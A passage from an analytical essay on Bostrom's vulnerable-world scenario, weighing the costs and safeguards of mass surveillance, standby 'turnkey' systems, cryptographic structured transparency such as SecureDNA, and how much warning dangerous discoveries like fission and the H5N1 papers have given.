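Ćirković thinks surveillance could also increase the danger it is meant to control. He asks what experiences turn someone into a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the members. He calls this the *Ye Wenjie effect*.

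The name comes from Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat her father to death in front of her, and the authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. She later works at a secret radio base, where she receives a message from another planet warning humans not to reply. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

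If the effect is real, it could create a vicious circle. A government expands surveillance to catch a few potential attackers, the surveillance gradually becomes oppressive, and the oppression creates more attackers, who seem to justify still more surveillance. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian ideologies and trying to deradicalize people who might want to destroy civilization. He hopes deradicalization will often be possible with those who turned against the world because they opposed a totalitarian government, since their opposition suggests some moral sense.

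The novel illustrates the idea but is not evidence that the effect exists. Even in the story, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity. Ćirković also cites scholars on the morbid character of totalitarian movements, such as the Spanish Falangists, whose slogan was "Long live death!" This supports a connection between totalitarian ideology and a taste for destruction, but it does not show that victims of repression become more likely to attempt mass murder, or that surveillance without mass repression has any such effect. Ćirković gives no figures for either effect.

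Bostrom's assumptions about how many attackers a technology might need also limit how much the effect would matter. If oppression doubled the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, Type-1 risk would rise by only about 8 per cent. A tenfold increase would raise it by about a quarter. A working Panopticon might easily offset either increase. The effect would be worse if the system produced many enemies but was poor at catching them, or if the new enemies included people who worked for it.

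### What surveillance has already cost

Surveillance can do harm long before it produces a world tyranny, and researchers have measured some of the damage. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied the effects of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which had well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million. The Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so comparing places with many and few informers could be misleading. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of the borders of administrative districts. Each district's Stasi office ran its own recruitment, so similar counties could have quite different numbers of informers per head.

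The damage outlasted the organization that did the spying. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves.

These results carry over only partly to the Panopticon. Stasi informers were often colleagues, neighbours or friends, and learning that a friend has betrayed you probably damages trust more than knowing that software is analysing everyone. But in the optimistic version of "easy nukes", the state pays informants large rewards, which is much closer to the Stasi. The study also compares more and less intense spying within one dictatorship, so it doesn't show what surveillance would do in a democracy, or how much harm it does compared with no surveillance at all. The effect of watching everyone equally could be larger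 or smaller than the difference between two counties.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied a much less intrusive case. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the extent of the agency's online surveillance. Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months spanning the revelations. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Reading these articles was legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably students, voters or just curious.

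The surveillance had begun well before June 2013, so the study measures the effect of people learning about it. Some readers may have found the same information elsewhere, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. A camera around their necks would constantly remind people that someone might be watching, so they might avoid many more subjects, including the dangerous technologies that a democracy would need to discuss. But they might also get used to it, and the study lasted less than three years, too short a time to show how people would behave after twenty.

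The closest evidence on the technology itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software with records of unrest. Officials bought more of the software after protests in their area. To test whether it worked, the economists looked at weather that usually makes protests more likely. That weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the software. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products for both commercial customers and the government.

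The study is good evidence that officials can use the same cameras against protesters as against criminals, that this can help them stay in power, and that an industry with an interest in surveillance can grow as a result. But Chinese officials intended to suppress unrest, so the study does not show that a government with strong courts and a free press would do the same. Its results are most relevant to a worldwide system, which would have to operate in authoritarian countries too. Those governments would gain a powerful means of political control, perhaps paid for by richer countries, and other states could not withdraw it without leaving a gap in the protection.

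### Powers with expiry dates

A democracy can try to prevent permanent surveillance by making its legal basis expire unless legislators renew it. The economist Robert Higgs gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. He describes government as growing like a ratchet, expanding during a crisis and afterwards giving up only part of its new power. Higgs says that events after the attacks of 11 September 2001 followed almost the same pattern as earlier crises. US surveillance powers with expiry dates are a useful test of this safeguard, because Congress has to act to keep them.

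Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set it to expire at the end of 2005. It allowed the FBI to obtain court orders for business records and other "tangible things". Congress kept renewing it, and the government secretly relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most people learned of this only from Snowden's disclosures. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the bulk programme. Section 215 lapsed at the beginning of June, and a day later Congress restored it in a form that ended the NSA's bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it, although the government could still use it for investigations that had already begun.

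The expiry date did eventually end the power, but after more than 18 years instead of the original four. The deadlines achieved little while the bulk programme was secret, because few legislators and almost no members of the public knew what was being renewed. They became much more useful once people had learned about the programme from a leak and could object to it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, has been harder to end. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the law lets agencies intercept the communications of nearly 350,000 foreign targets abroad each year. The messages of Americans in touch with these targets can end up in the same database, and agents can search it for a particular American without specific court approval. For almost two decades, legislators from both parties have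 tried to require that approval. Intelligence officials say the requirement would make the programme less effective and endanger national security.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican defections in the House of Representatives defeated renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress instead extended the law by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with stricter rules on searches but no warrant requirement. To win over hardliners, House leaders had attached a ban on a government digital currency that does not yet exist, and the Senate would not accept the ban. Congress then extended the law by another 45 days. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance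 authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 expired for the first time.

The surveillance continued anyway. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that existing court orders allow the agencies to keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, because internet companies might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Senator Mark Warner thought Congress could pass a renewal that year only by attaching it to a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected that this would avoid an open debate and vote on reforms, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

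The same groups claim that officials have used Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, says that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches now follow the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which argues against the programme, replies that agencies have used filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording this as searching. Auditors would not have counted those searches. The court ruling that reportedly criticized the practice is still secret, so outsiders cannot check how serious the problem was. The Panopticon would have the same weakness if its supervisors had to rely on records kept by the people they supervised.

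Both programmes are much narrower than the Panopticon, and ending either one does not require other countries' agreement. A worldwide system would be harder to end, because each government might fear that if it stopped first, it would put its neighbours at risk or be punished.

Expiry dates are also an awkward safeguard for a system that has to stop every attack. Section 702 lapsed partly because of a dispute about digital currency, and a similar dispute could shut down the Panopticon on the day someone released a pathogen. Legislators could prevent this by letting the monitoring continue while they argued, as the court orders have done for Section 702, but then the expiry date would no longer guarantee that the monitoring ever stopped.

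## Building the system but keeping it switched off

Instead of putting an expiry date on surveillance that has already begun, a government could build a system and leave it off until an emergency. Bostrom suggests this compromise and says it may be feasible in theory. States would develop the means of surveillance and interception in advance, but would not use them anywhere near fully until a dangerous discovery made it necessary. Such a *standby system* could be ready with only hours or days of warning, and people could meanwhile live much as they do now.

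How quickly it could start depends on how much of it exists beforehand, which Bostrom leaves open. The table gives four possibilities.

| What exists beforehand | What remains to be done in an emergency | What a government could misuse in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that record everyone, with the recordings locked | Unlock the recordings | Past recordings and live video |
| Cameras in place but switched off | Switch them on | Live video |
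| Cameras in warehouses | Hand them out and connect them | Very little until people wear them |
| Laws, designs and trained staff | Make and install all the equipment | The legal powers |

The first two could work within hours, but the third would be hard to start that quickly. If a country of 60 million people opened 10,000 distribution centres, each would have to equip 3,000 people a day to finish in two days. A standby system meant for very short warnings therefore needs cameras already in place, and this is also the kind of system a government could most easily abuse.

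### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom concedes that a system on standby would have some of the drawbacks of one in full use and could make oppression more likely. He calls it a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. Salon had already used the phrase in 2013 as the headline of an article praising the argument that Bostrom quotes.

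That argument comes from Julian Sanchez, a research fellow at the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. He made it in June 2013, in reply to a colleague who had defended the NSA's bulk collection of metadata, such as records of who called whom. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials may activate only with a warrant. He argues that even if officials obeyed the law scrupulously for many years, the cameras would be hard to dismantle, and would be too powerful a tool if the wrong people gained control of them. Those people might not be malicious, only panicking or too confident in their own secret judgement of the public good. Supporters of a standby system should worry most about panic, because they intend officials to turn the system on when everyone is frightened.

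The legal limits may also be weaker than they look. In *Statement of Julian Sanchez*, his December 2013 testimony to a Senate committee, Sanchez discussed a discontinued programme that had collected internet metadata in bulk. It relied on a legal power that the public had understood to be limited and targeted.

Bostrom thinks the extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for general protection against Type-1 dangers. He would try to reduce it through *structured transparency*, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only what it needs and no party can operate the system alone. He suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job well and is also "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he treats whether anyone would manage to build one as a separate question.

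### How structured transparency works

The aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot reveals how many people voted for each candidate without revealing how any one of them voted. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems that usually make this difficult. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful information often includes private details, as when a surveillance video meant to locate one suspect also shows everyone else in the street. And an overseer who checks for misuse could also misuse the information.

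They divide the solution into five parts, which would work roughly as follows in a camera system.

The system first takes in data from cameras. Each camera could attach a digital signature to its video to prove that the video came from that camera and that nobody had altered it, which is called *input verification*. The system must also let computers process the video without letting their operators watch it, which is called *input privacy*.

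The software then runs a search that the parties have agreed on, perhaps for people assembling a particular weapon. With *secure multi-party computation*, several computers can jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Trask and colleagues say that in theory many such methods can perform any computation, but secure multi-party computation requires a lot of communication between the computers, and homomorphic encryption requires a lot of calculation. Either requirement could be a serious obstacle to searching live video of a whole population.

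Somebody has to approve the search and any later change to it. Trask and colleagues call this *flow governance*. The parties can split a cryptographic key among themselves so that the computation runs only if enough of them take part.

*Output privacy* requires that the result reveal only what its recipient is entitled to know. For statistics, researchers can use *differential privacy*, which typically adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the totals. This works well for tracking an epidemic, but it cannot protect the person whom a police search picks out, because the search is meant to identify someone. That person's protection has to come from a narrow search and a fair investigation afterwards.

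Finally, an auditor checks that the computers ran the approved search and no other. Traditionally, the auditor had to look at the data to do this, but cryptographic *output verification* can make that unnecessary. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) keeps the same five parts and stresses that privacy often has to be balanced against verification, because people who receive a result need a reason to trust it.

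### Screening DNA without reading the order

SecureDNA, a free system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, already does something like this. Biotechnology companies may not want anyone to see the sequences they order, which can be valuable trade secrets. The screeners do not want to publish their full list of dangerous sequences, because attackers could use it to learn what to make and how to avoid detection. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check orders against the list without revealing either.

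The DNA supplier's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and scrambles them. A database holds dangerous pieces scrambled in the same way, so the system can find matches without the database containing a readable sequence. SecureDNA scrambles the pieces using a secret key held by separate "keyservers", which limit how many pieces anyone can scramble. With ordinary scrambling, someone could scramble every possible piece and see which ones matched.

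The keyservers must not see the order. A standard way to arrange this is for the supplier to turn a piece into a number *m*, choose a random number β, and send *m*^β. The keyserver raises this to its secret power *k* and sends it back. The supplier then removes β:

((*m*^β)^*k*)^(1/β) = *m*^*k*

In a suitable kind of arithmetic, the keyserver cannot discover *m* and the supplier cannot discover *k*. The supplier sends only *m*^*k* to the database.

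Whoever controlled a single keyserver could still expose everyone, so SecureDNA divides the key. In Baum and colleagues' example, there are five keyservers and any three can do the work. The key could be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, with each server holding one point on the curve as its share. Three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but two reveal nothing about the key because many parabolas pass through them. SecureDNA's servers can use their shares together without ever reconstructing the key, and they replace the shares regularly. The system can keep running with two servers offline, and a thief would have to break into three between replacements to get the key.

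The database accepts the order, marks it as needing an alert, or denies it. It also signs a dated record of the check, which the supplier can keep as proof. A denial is binding on a benchtop machine but only advisory for a large supplier. Laboratories with permission to work with a dangerous sequence can submit an exemption.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and the system denied about 0.4 per cent of the genes. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none was a random false alarm. The screening is also cheap, at about $8,000 a year for a prototype that can check ten billion letters. These results are good evidence that screening need not burden ordinary customers, but the test used ordinary orders, so it does not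 show how many attackers would get through.

Watching people would be much harder than screening DNA. A piece of DNA either matches an entry on the list or does not, whereas a person carrying a battery and a sheet of glass may be building a bomb or repairing a lamp. A secret list would also be more worrying. By design, nobody knows everything on SecureDNA's list, and scientists can add a threat without telling the people who run the servers. If a camera system worked this way, a government might add the signs of an organized protest, and the keyholders could not know. They would need to see what they were approving, even though this would sometimes show them how to make the weapon.

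### Nielsen, Brin and the option of erasing everything

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls such surveillance *provably beneficial*. "Beneficial" would include many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science and technology. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere.

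He is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done so little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median citizen. He wants to know why these organizations have been less harmful than the Stasi and whether better design could prevent the harm they still do, though he does not recommend copying any of them. Part of the answer may be that, unlike a government with a Panopticon, Apple cannot imprison anyone and can lose its customers to other phone makers.

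Nielsen is encouraged that some obvious ideas have barely been tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work between people with different motives. However, he says that surveillance is naturally more of a monopoly than computing is, which makes it hard to see where the competition would come from. His proposal is a sketch, and he leaves the design for later work.

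The science-fiction author David Brin took a different approach in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cheap cameras and databases to erode privacy anyway, and wanted citizens to be able to watch the authorities in return. In a Panopticon, this might mean letting the public see what happens inside the monitoring stations. In 2008, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the transparent society a myth. One difficulty is that an officer who watches you can have you arrested, but you usually can't have the officer arrested.

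Openness would also be dangerous if the officers were looking at instructions for mass destruction. Even Bostrom's panel of 100 citizens could learn from a clip how to make the weapon. The authorities could safely publish how often they activated the system, for how long, and how many people they arrested. That would help the public notice widespread abuse, though probably not the persecution of a few dissidents.

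Software could also examine each recording and immediately erase it unless it found something suspicious. The analysis could run inside the tag, so that most video never left it. A later government would then have no archive of everybody's past to search. But when a new danger appeared, investigators could not look back to find out who had already bought the materials, and auditors could not see what the software had missed. Keeping encrypted recordings for a week would reduce both problems. Any government that controlled the software could still stop the erasing and start an archive.

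### Can anyone know that an unused system works?

Bostrom notes that even a well-intentioned surveillance project might have technical bugs or institutional flaws that appear only after a period of normal operation. A camera network kept on standby would have no such period, so its first real test would come when failure could be disastrous. SecureDNA, by contrast, can learn from the orders it screens every day.

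Exercises would help to test the system. Suppose a government sends 300 volunteers to act out the preparations for an attack, and the system detects them all. A system that missed one volunteer in a hundred would detect all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the government could be fairly confident that its system misses fewer volunteers than that. The system might miss more real attackers, because they would be trying to avoid detection, perhaps using a method that nobody had thought to test.

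Measuring false alarms is more awkward because it requires watching ordinary people. A government could ask for volunteers, but people who agree to wear a camera may behave differently from those who refuse. Switching the system on everywhere for a day each year would be a much better test, but the system would then be only partly on standby, and the yearly test would accustom people to the cameras and give officials a regular opportunity to misuse them.

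### Who may turn it on, and on what evidence?

Barnett and Scher face a similar problem in their plan for an AI "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They suggest that the United States government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states might control it. They leave open which would be best, what the chain of command should be, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. They suggest different levels of activation, so that weaker evidence could trigger a less drastic response.

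A simple calculation shows why the evidence is a problem. Let *F* be the harm done by activating the system for a false alarm, and *M* the additional loss from failing to activate it in a real emergency. If *p* is the chance that the emergency is real, activation is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real emergency would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should activate the system whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds 1 per cent. Alarms that only just met this standard would be false 99 times in 100. Officials following a sensible rule for preventing catastrophes could therefore switch on mass surveillance many times when there was no emergency, and a dishonest government could easily meet such a low standard.

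This makes the rules for switching it off especially important. The law could end each activation after three days unless an independent body renewed it, and could require officials to try narrower measures first. But the public might never be able to judge whether an activation was justified, because the evidence could be the instructions officials were trying to suppress.

### Could several keyholders act within hours?

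Requiring several keyholders to agree makes misuse harder and delay more likely. Suppose there are five, each with a 90 per cent chance of approving a genuine emergency in time and a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse. If they act independently, the chances are as follows.

| Approvals required | Activation in a genuine emergency | Activation for an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | more than 99.9% | 41% |
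| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five keyholders to agree looks much better than requiring one or all five. But real keyholders would not be independent. If they all lived in one country, its government could threaten them all. If they represented rival states, several might refuse because they suspected a trick. Human keyholders would also be slower than SecureDNA's keyservers, which respond almost instantly because they do not have to judge whether an emergency is real. People would need to find experts, read the evidence and perhaps argue about it overnight.

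The difficulty grows if every country must act. If 190 countries each have five keyholders and need three of them to approve, the chance that all 190 systems would start in time is about 20 per cent. A single international panel would avoid this problem, but it would create one authority that could switch on surveillance everywhere. States could also let the system start automatically and give the keyholders two days to stop it, but then whoever controlled the alarm would control the system during that time.

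### Could a government remove the safeguards?

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the owner of a DNA synthesizer can avoid using SecureDNA unless the machine's hardware requires it. A government that owned the cameras could likewise get around the encryption by copying the video before it was encrypted, installing different software, or passing a law ordering the keyholders to cooperate. Placing some keyholders abroad would not help if the government could get the video without the key.

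The safeguards would still be worth having. They could stop an officer from spying on a former partner and make it harder for criminals to steal everyone's recordings. They might also slow a government down, because it would need engineers to alter millions of devices, and some of those engineers might alert the public. Foreign inspectors could examine the hardware for hidden connections, though a government planning a coup might expel them first.

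Trask and colleagues accept that no technology can fully solve the copying problem and describe their tools as "morally agnostic". A ruler could use perfectly private computation to manipulate people. Cryptography can enforce an agreement about who may learn what, but only while the people who control the machines allow it. This weakness is especially serious for a standby system, because the cameras would already be in place.

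### Institutions on standby

States can also prepare institutions without preparing to watch everyone. They could agree in advance that inspectors may enter certain laboratories at short notice, that particular evidence will trigger an emergency meeting, or that governments may temporarily stop the sale of a dangerous material. These powers could remain unused for years.

Barnett and Scher's Off Switch is closer to this kind of preparation, because it would focus on AI projects and the computing equipment they need. They recommend asking which parts states must build well in advance and which they could build at short notice, and they consider starting with a version in one country. They prefer a treaty that binds all its members equally, which they think is less likely to lead to authoritarian control than one country imposing a halt on the others. They still rate the risk of a lasting bad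 outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium, and they list preventing illegitimate power grabs among the unsolved problems.

DNA screening could support an emergency power that is fast and narrow. If the method posted by Bostrom's imagined blogger required a particular synthetic sequence, scientists could add that sequence to the SecureDNA database, and participating suppliers could start refusing orders for it without learning why. Suppliers outside the system could still sell it, and attackers might already have it. But the government would not need to put a camera in anyone's home, and if it abused the power by blocking harmless research, laboratories would notice that their orders had failed.

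Institutions of this kind would also be easier to test. Officials can rehearse an emergency meeting or inspect a laboratory without invading the privacy of the whole population. A corrupt government could still invent an emergency, but it would gain only access to some laboratories and the power to stop some sales, far less than a record of everyone's conversations.

However, such institutions could only shorten the delay before a larger system was ready to protect against "easy nukes". If states would need six years to agree on worldwide surveillance and four years to build it, settling the law and the triggers beforehand would still leave them unprotected for the four years of building.

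## How much warning a dangerous discovery gives

Surveillance and governance that take four years to build would be ready in time if a dangerous discovery came with five years' warning. We can't measure the warning for a discovery that hasn't happened, but we can divide the process into stages, see how long they took in past cases, and ask what makes some of them short.

### From first suspicion to general use

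A dangerous technology can pass through five stages:

1. **First suspicion.** Somebody realizes that it might be possible.
2. **Demonstration.** Somebody shows that it works, or that the crucial part does.
3. **Publication.** The result reaches people outside the original group.
4. **Use by specialists.** People with the right training and equipment can repeat it.
5. **Use by the general public.** People with ordinary skills can do it too.

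The order can vary, and several stages can arrive together. Warning time starts when the danger becomes clearly visible, which might happen at any of the first three stages. It ends sooner for more destructive technologies. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, protection must be working by the time a few specialists can make the pathogen. Civilization might survive without protection for longer if each attack destroys one city, until the general public can carry out attacks.

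In Bostrom's more hopeful case, a technology is hard to use at first, which delays the last stage by several years. In the blogger case, the last three stages take only days. Which case is more likely depends on how much skill and equipment people still need once they know the result. In "easy nukes" they need almost none, because they lacked only the idea.

### Why the number of capable people matters

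Suppose one person in a million would carry out an attack if able to. If *N* people are able to, the chance that at least one would attack is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

| People able to attack | Chance of at least one attacker | Average number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% | 10 |

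The length of the reprieve therefore depends on how fast the number of capable people grows. Growing from 10,000 to a million takes between six and seven doublings, which is more than six years if the number doubles every year and about 20 months if it doubles every three months.

The one-in-a-million figure is Bostrom's guess, and specialists may not resemble the general population. Years of training might put off many unstable people, but someone who already wants to attack might train for that purpose. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. If one such group placed a single member in a field of 10,000 experts, that field would certainly contain an attacker, however rare attackers were in the general population.

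### Sotos's model of civilization's lifetime

The table does not show how long an attacker would take to act. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) built a simple model that includes this delay. He wanted to estimate how long civilizations last once they can communicate between stars, partly to explain why astronomers have not found any others.

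His model has two quantities. *E* is the number of individuals, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization. *P* is the chance that any one of them will trigger it in a given year, whether from hatred, mental illness or incompetence. Civilization ends the first time anyone does. The chance of surviving for *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

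Sotos estimates that *E* is about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He then asks how far it might rise if someone discovered a genetic technique that could end civilization. As a rough guide, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 papers, with about 1.56 million different author names. Roughly 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

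The formula gives these median survival times:

| People able to end civilization (*E*) | *P* = 1 in a million | *P* = 1 in 10 million | *P* = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 years | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 8 months | 7 years | 690 years |

A government would not want to wait for an even chance of disaster. Sotos suggests comparing the time needed to develop a defence with the time until the risk reaches 1 per cent, which is about a seventieth of the median. For 10,000 people with the capability and a *P* of one in 10 million, the risk reaches that level in about ten years. This resembles the comparison between warning time and build time, except that Sotos counts from when people acquire the capability, whether or not anyone has noticed the danger.

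He also imagines a future in which a million hospital employees engineer viruses every day to treat cancer and other diseases. If a technique emerged that let any of them end civilization, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk under 1 per cent for ten years. He thinks human nature may make such a low value impossible. The basic model assumes that *E* stays constant. If *E* grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

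### Objections to the model

The weakest part of the model is *P*, which nobody has measured. In each row of the table, the median is about a thousand times longer at the lowest *P* than at the highest. Sotos concludes that the median is decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society, but other values give very different medians.

The estimate of *E* is also only a guide to how many people have relevant skills. Someone who writes papers on genetics cannot necessarily make and deliver a weapon, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms. His figure is also conditional on a technique that nobody has yet described.

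He also assumes that every attempt succeeds, though real attackers often fail. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the median would be about a hundred times longer, and an average of 99 failures would come before the first success. Some of those failures would probably alert governments, so the model leaves out one of the main ways a society might be warned.

Sotos argues that letting *P* vary around an average would only shorten the expected survival time. This is true if we know the average and some people are more dangerous than others. But uncertainty about the average lengthens the expected survival time. Suppose that a million people can end civilization and that the average *P* is one in 10 million. The chance of surviving 50 years is then less than 1 per cent. Now suppose that the average is equally likely to be one in a billion or about two in 10 million. Our best estimate of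 *P* is the same, but the chance of surviving 50 years is about 48 per cent, because civilization would very probably survive if the lower figure were right.

Another objection is that people would eventually develop defences, so *E* would not stay high for long. Sotos replies that attackers could switch to a new method each time defenders dealt with an old one, that a medicine might not reach people before the attack took hold, and that some defences may be impossible in principle. He adds that people have to decide to use a defence in time, and an attacker could interfere with that decision. He admits these replies are speculative. They give good reason to doubt that defences will always arrive in time, but they don't show that every delay would be long enough for someone to exploit.

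Sotos built on an earlier model by a researcher named Cooper, which illustrates how much a population's survival time depends on what counts as its end. As Sotos describes it, Cooper imagined ten billion people, each with a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that would kill about half the population. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the population took an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000. But there would be about a thousand attacks a year at first, so the population would pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the population, almost immediately. For most of the 8,000 years, there would be too few people left to produce many attackers.

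### Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1949

In September 1933, Leo Szilard suspected that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms could split, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks.

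Early in 1939, Szilard asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish work that might help lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring. Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt in August. During 1940, American physicists began to withhold their papers on fission, but by then the main idea was public. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

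The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies had helped the Soviet project, but according to Bostrom, who draws on the historian David Holloway, it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

The first nuclear test came more than six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and it was another four years before a second country had the bomb. Physicists and a few governments therefore had a long warning, but the governments used the time to build the weapon and did not seriously try to agree on controls until after the war. Almost everyone else learned of the danger when Hiroshima was destroyed, three weeks after the secret test. Who receives the warning matters because a democracy may be unable to build a large protective system while only a few officials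 know why it needs one.

Secrecy also probably doesn't explain most of the delay. The crucial publications appeared six years before the demonstration, and the number of nuclear powers stayed small because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to produce. If a battery and some glass had been enough to build a bomb, the Paris group's readers might have needed only weeks.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011 and 2012

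In 2011, two research teams submitted papers about whether H5N1 avian influenza could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, which worked in the United States and Japan. The responses came over the following months:

- **December 2011.** An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out details that might help someone repeat the work.
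- **January 2012.** Influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they eventually extended to about a year.
- **February 2012.** Experts at a meeting held by the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full, after a further delay.
- **March 2012.** The American board examined revised versions and withdrew its objection to publication.
- **April 2012.** The Dutch government granted Fouchier the export licence it had required him to obtain.
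- **May and June 2012.** *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper, and *Science* published Fouchier's.

The authorities therefore learned of the results several months before publication, but the argument began only after the experiments were finished. The delay also depended on scientists who were willing to use journals and wait for permission, and Bostrom's blogger would do neither.

No publicly known attack has followed in the 14 years since publication. This is weak evidence that specialized work can remain difficult for years after it is published, because we do not know how many people could have repeated the work or whether any of them wanted to misuse it. Sotos cites both papers as demonstrations that small research groups can already engineer dangerous microorganisms.

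### Are small groups becoming more destructive?

If dangerous abilities were spreading gradually, a rising trend in the harm done by individuals and small groups might give warning. Many people in the technology world believe there is such a trend. Hanson lists the sources of harm they mention, including guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. In 2018 he wrote that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing a rising trend for any of them.

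Hanson quotes two people in support. One of them, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Someone in an ancient city could have started a fire that killed thousands, which makes the claim more plausible, but the remark Hanson quotes includes no data.

Anders Sandberg plotted an index, devised by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, of how many people different weapons could theoretically kill. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But when Sandberg divided lethality by cost, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Armies had become far more destructive, but he found no strong trend in how destructive small groups could be.

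A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, which is a fair criticism of using cost to judge what a small group could do. An index of weapons is also of limited use for judging a self-spreading pathogen, because the damage depends less on the attacker's budget.

Measurements now show AI improving in one of Hanson's categories, computer hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which used 291 hacking tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The firm estimated the length of task that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. This length rose from 30 seconds for a model released in 2019 to about three hours for the best models tested in 2026, doubling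 every 5.7 months since 2024.

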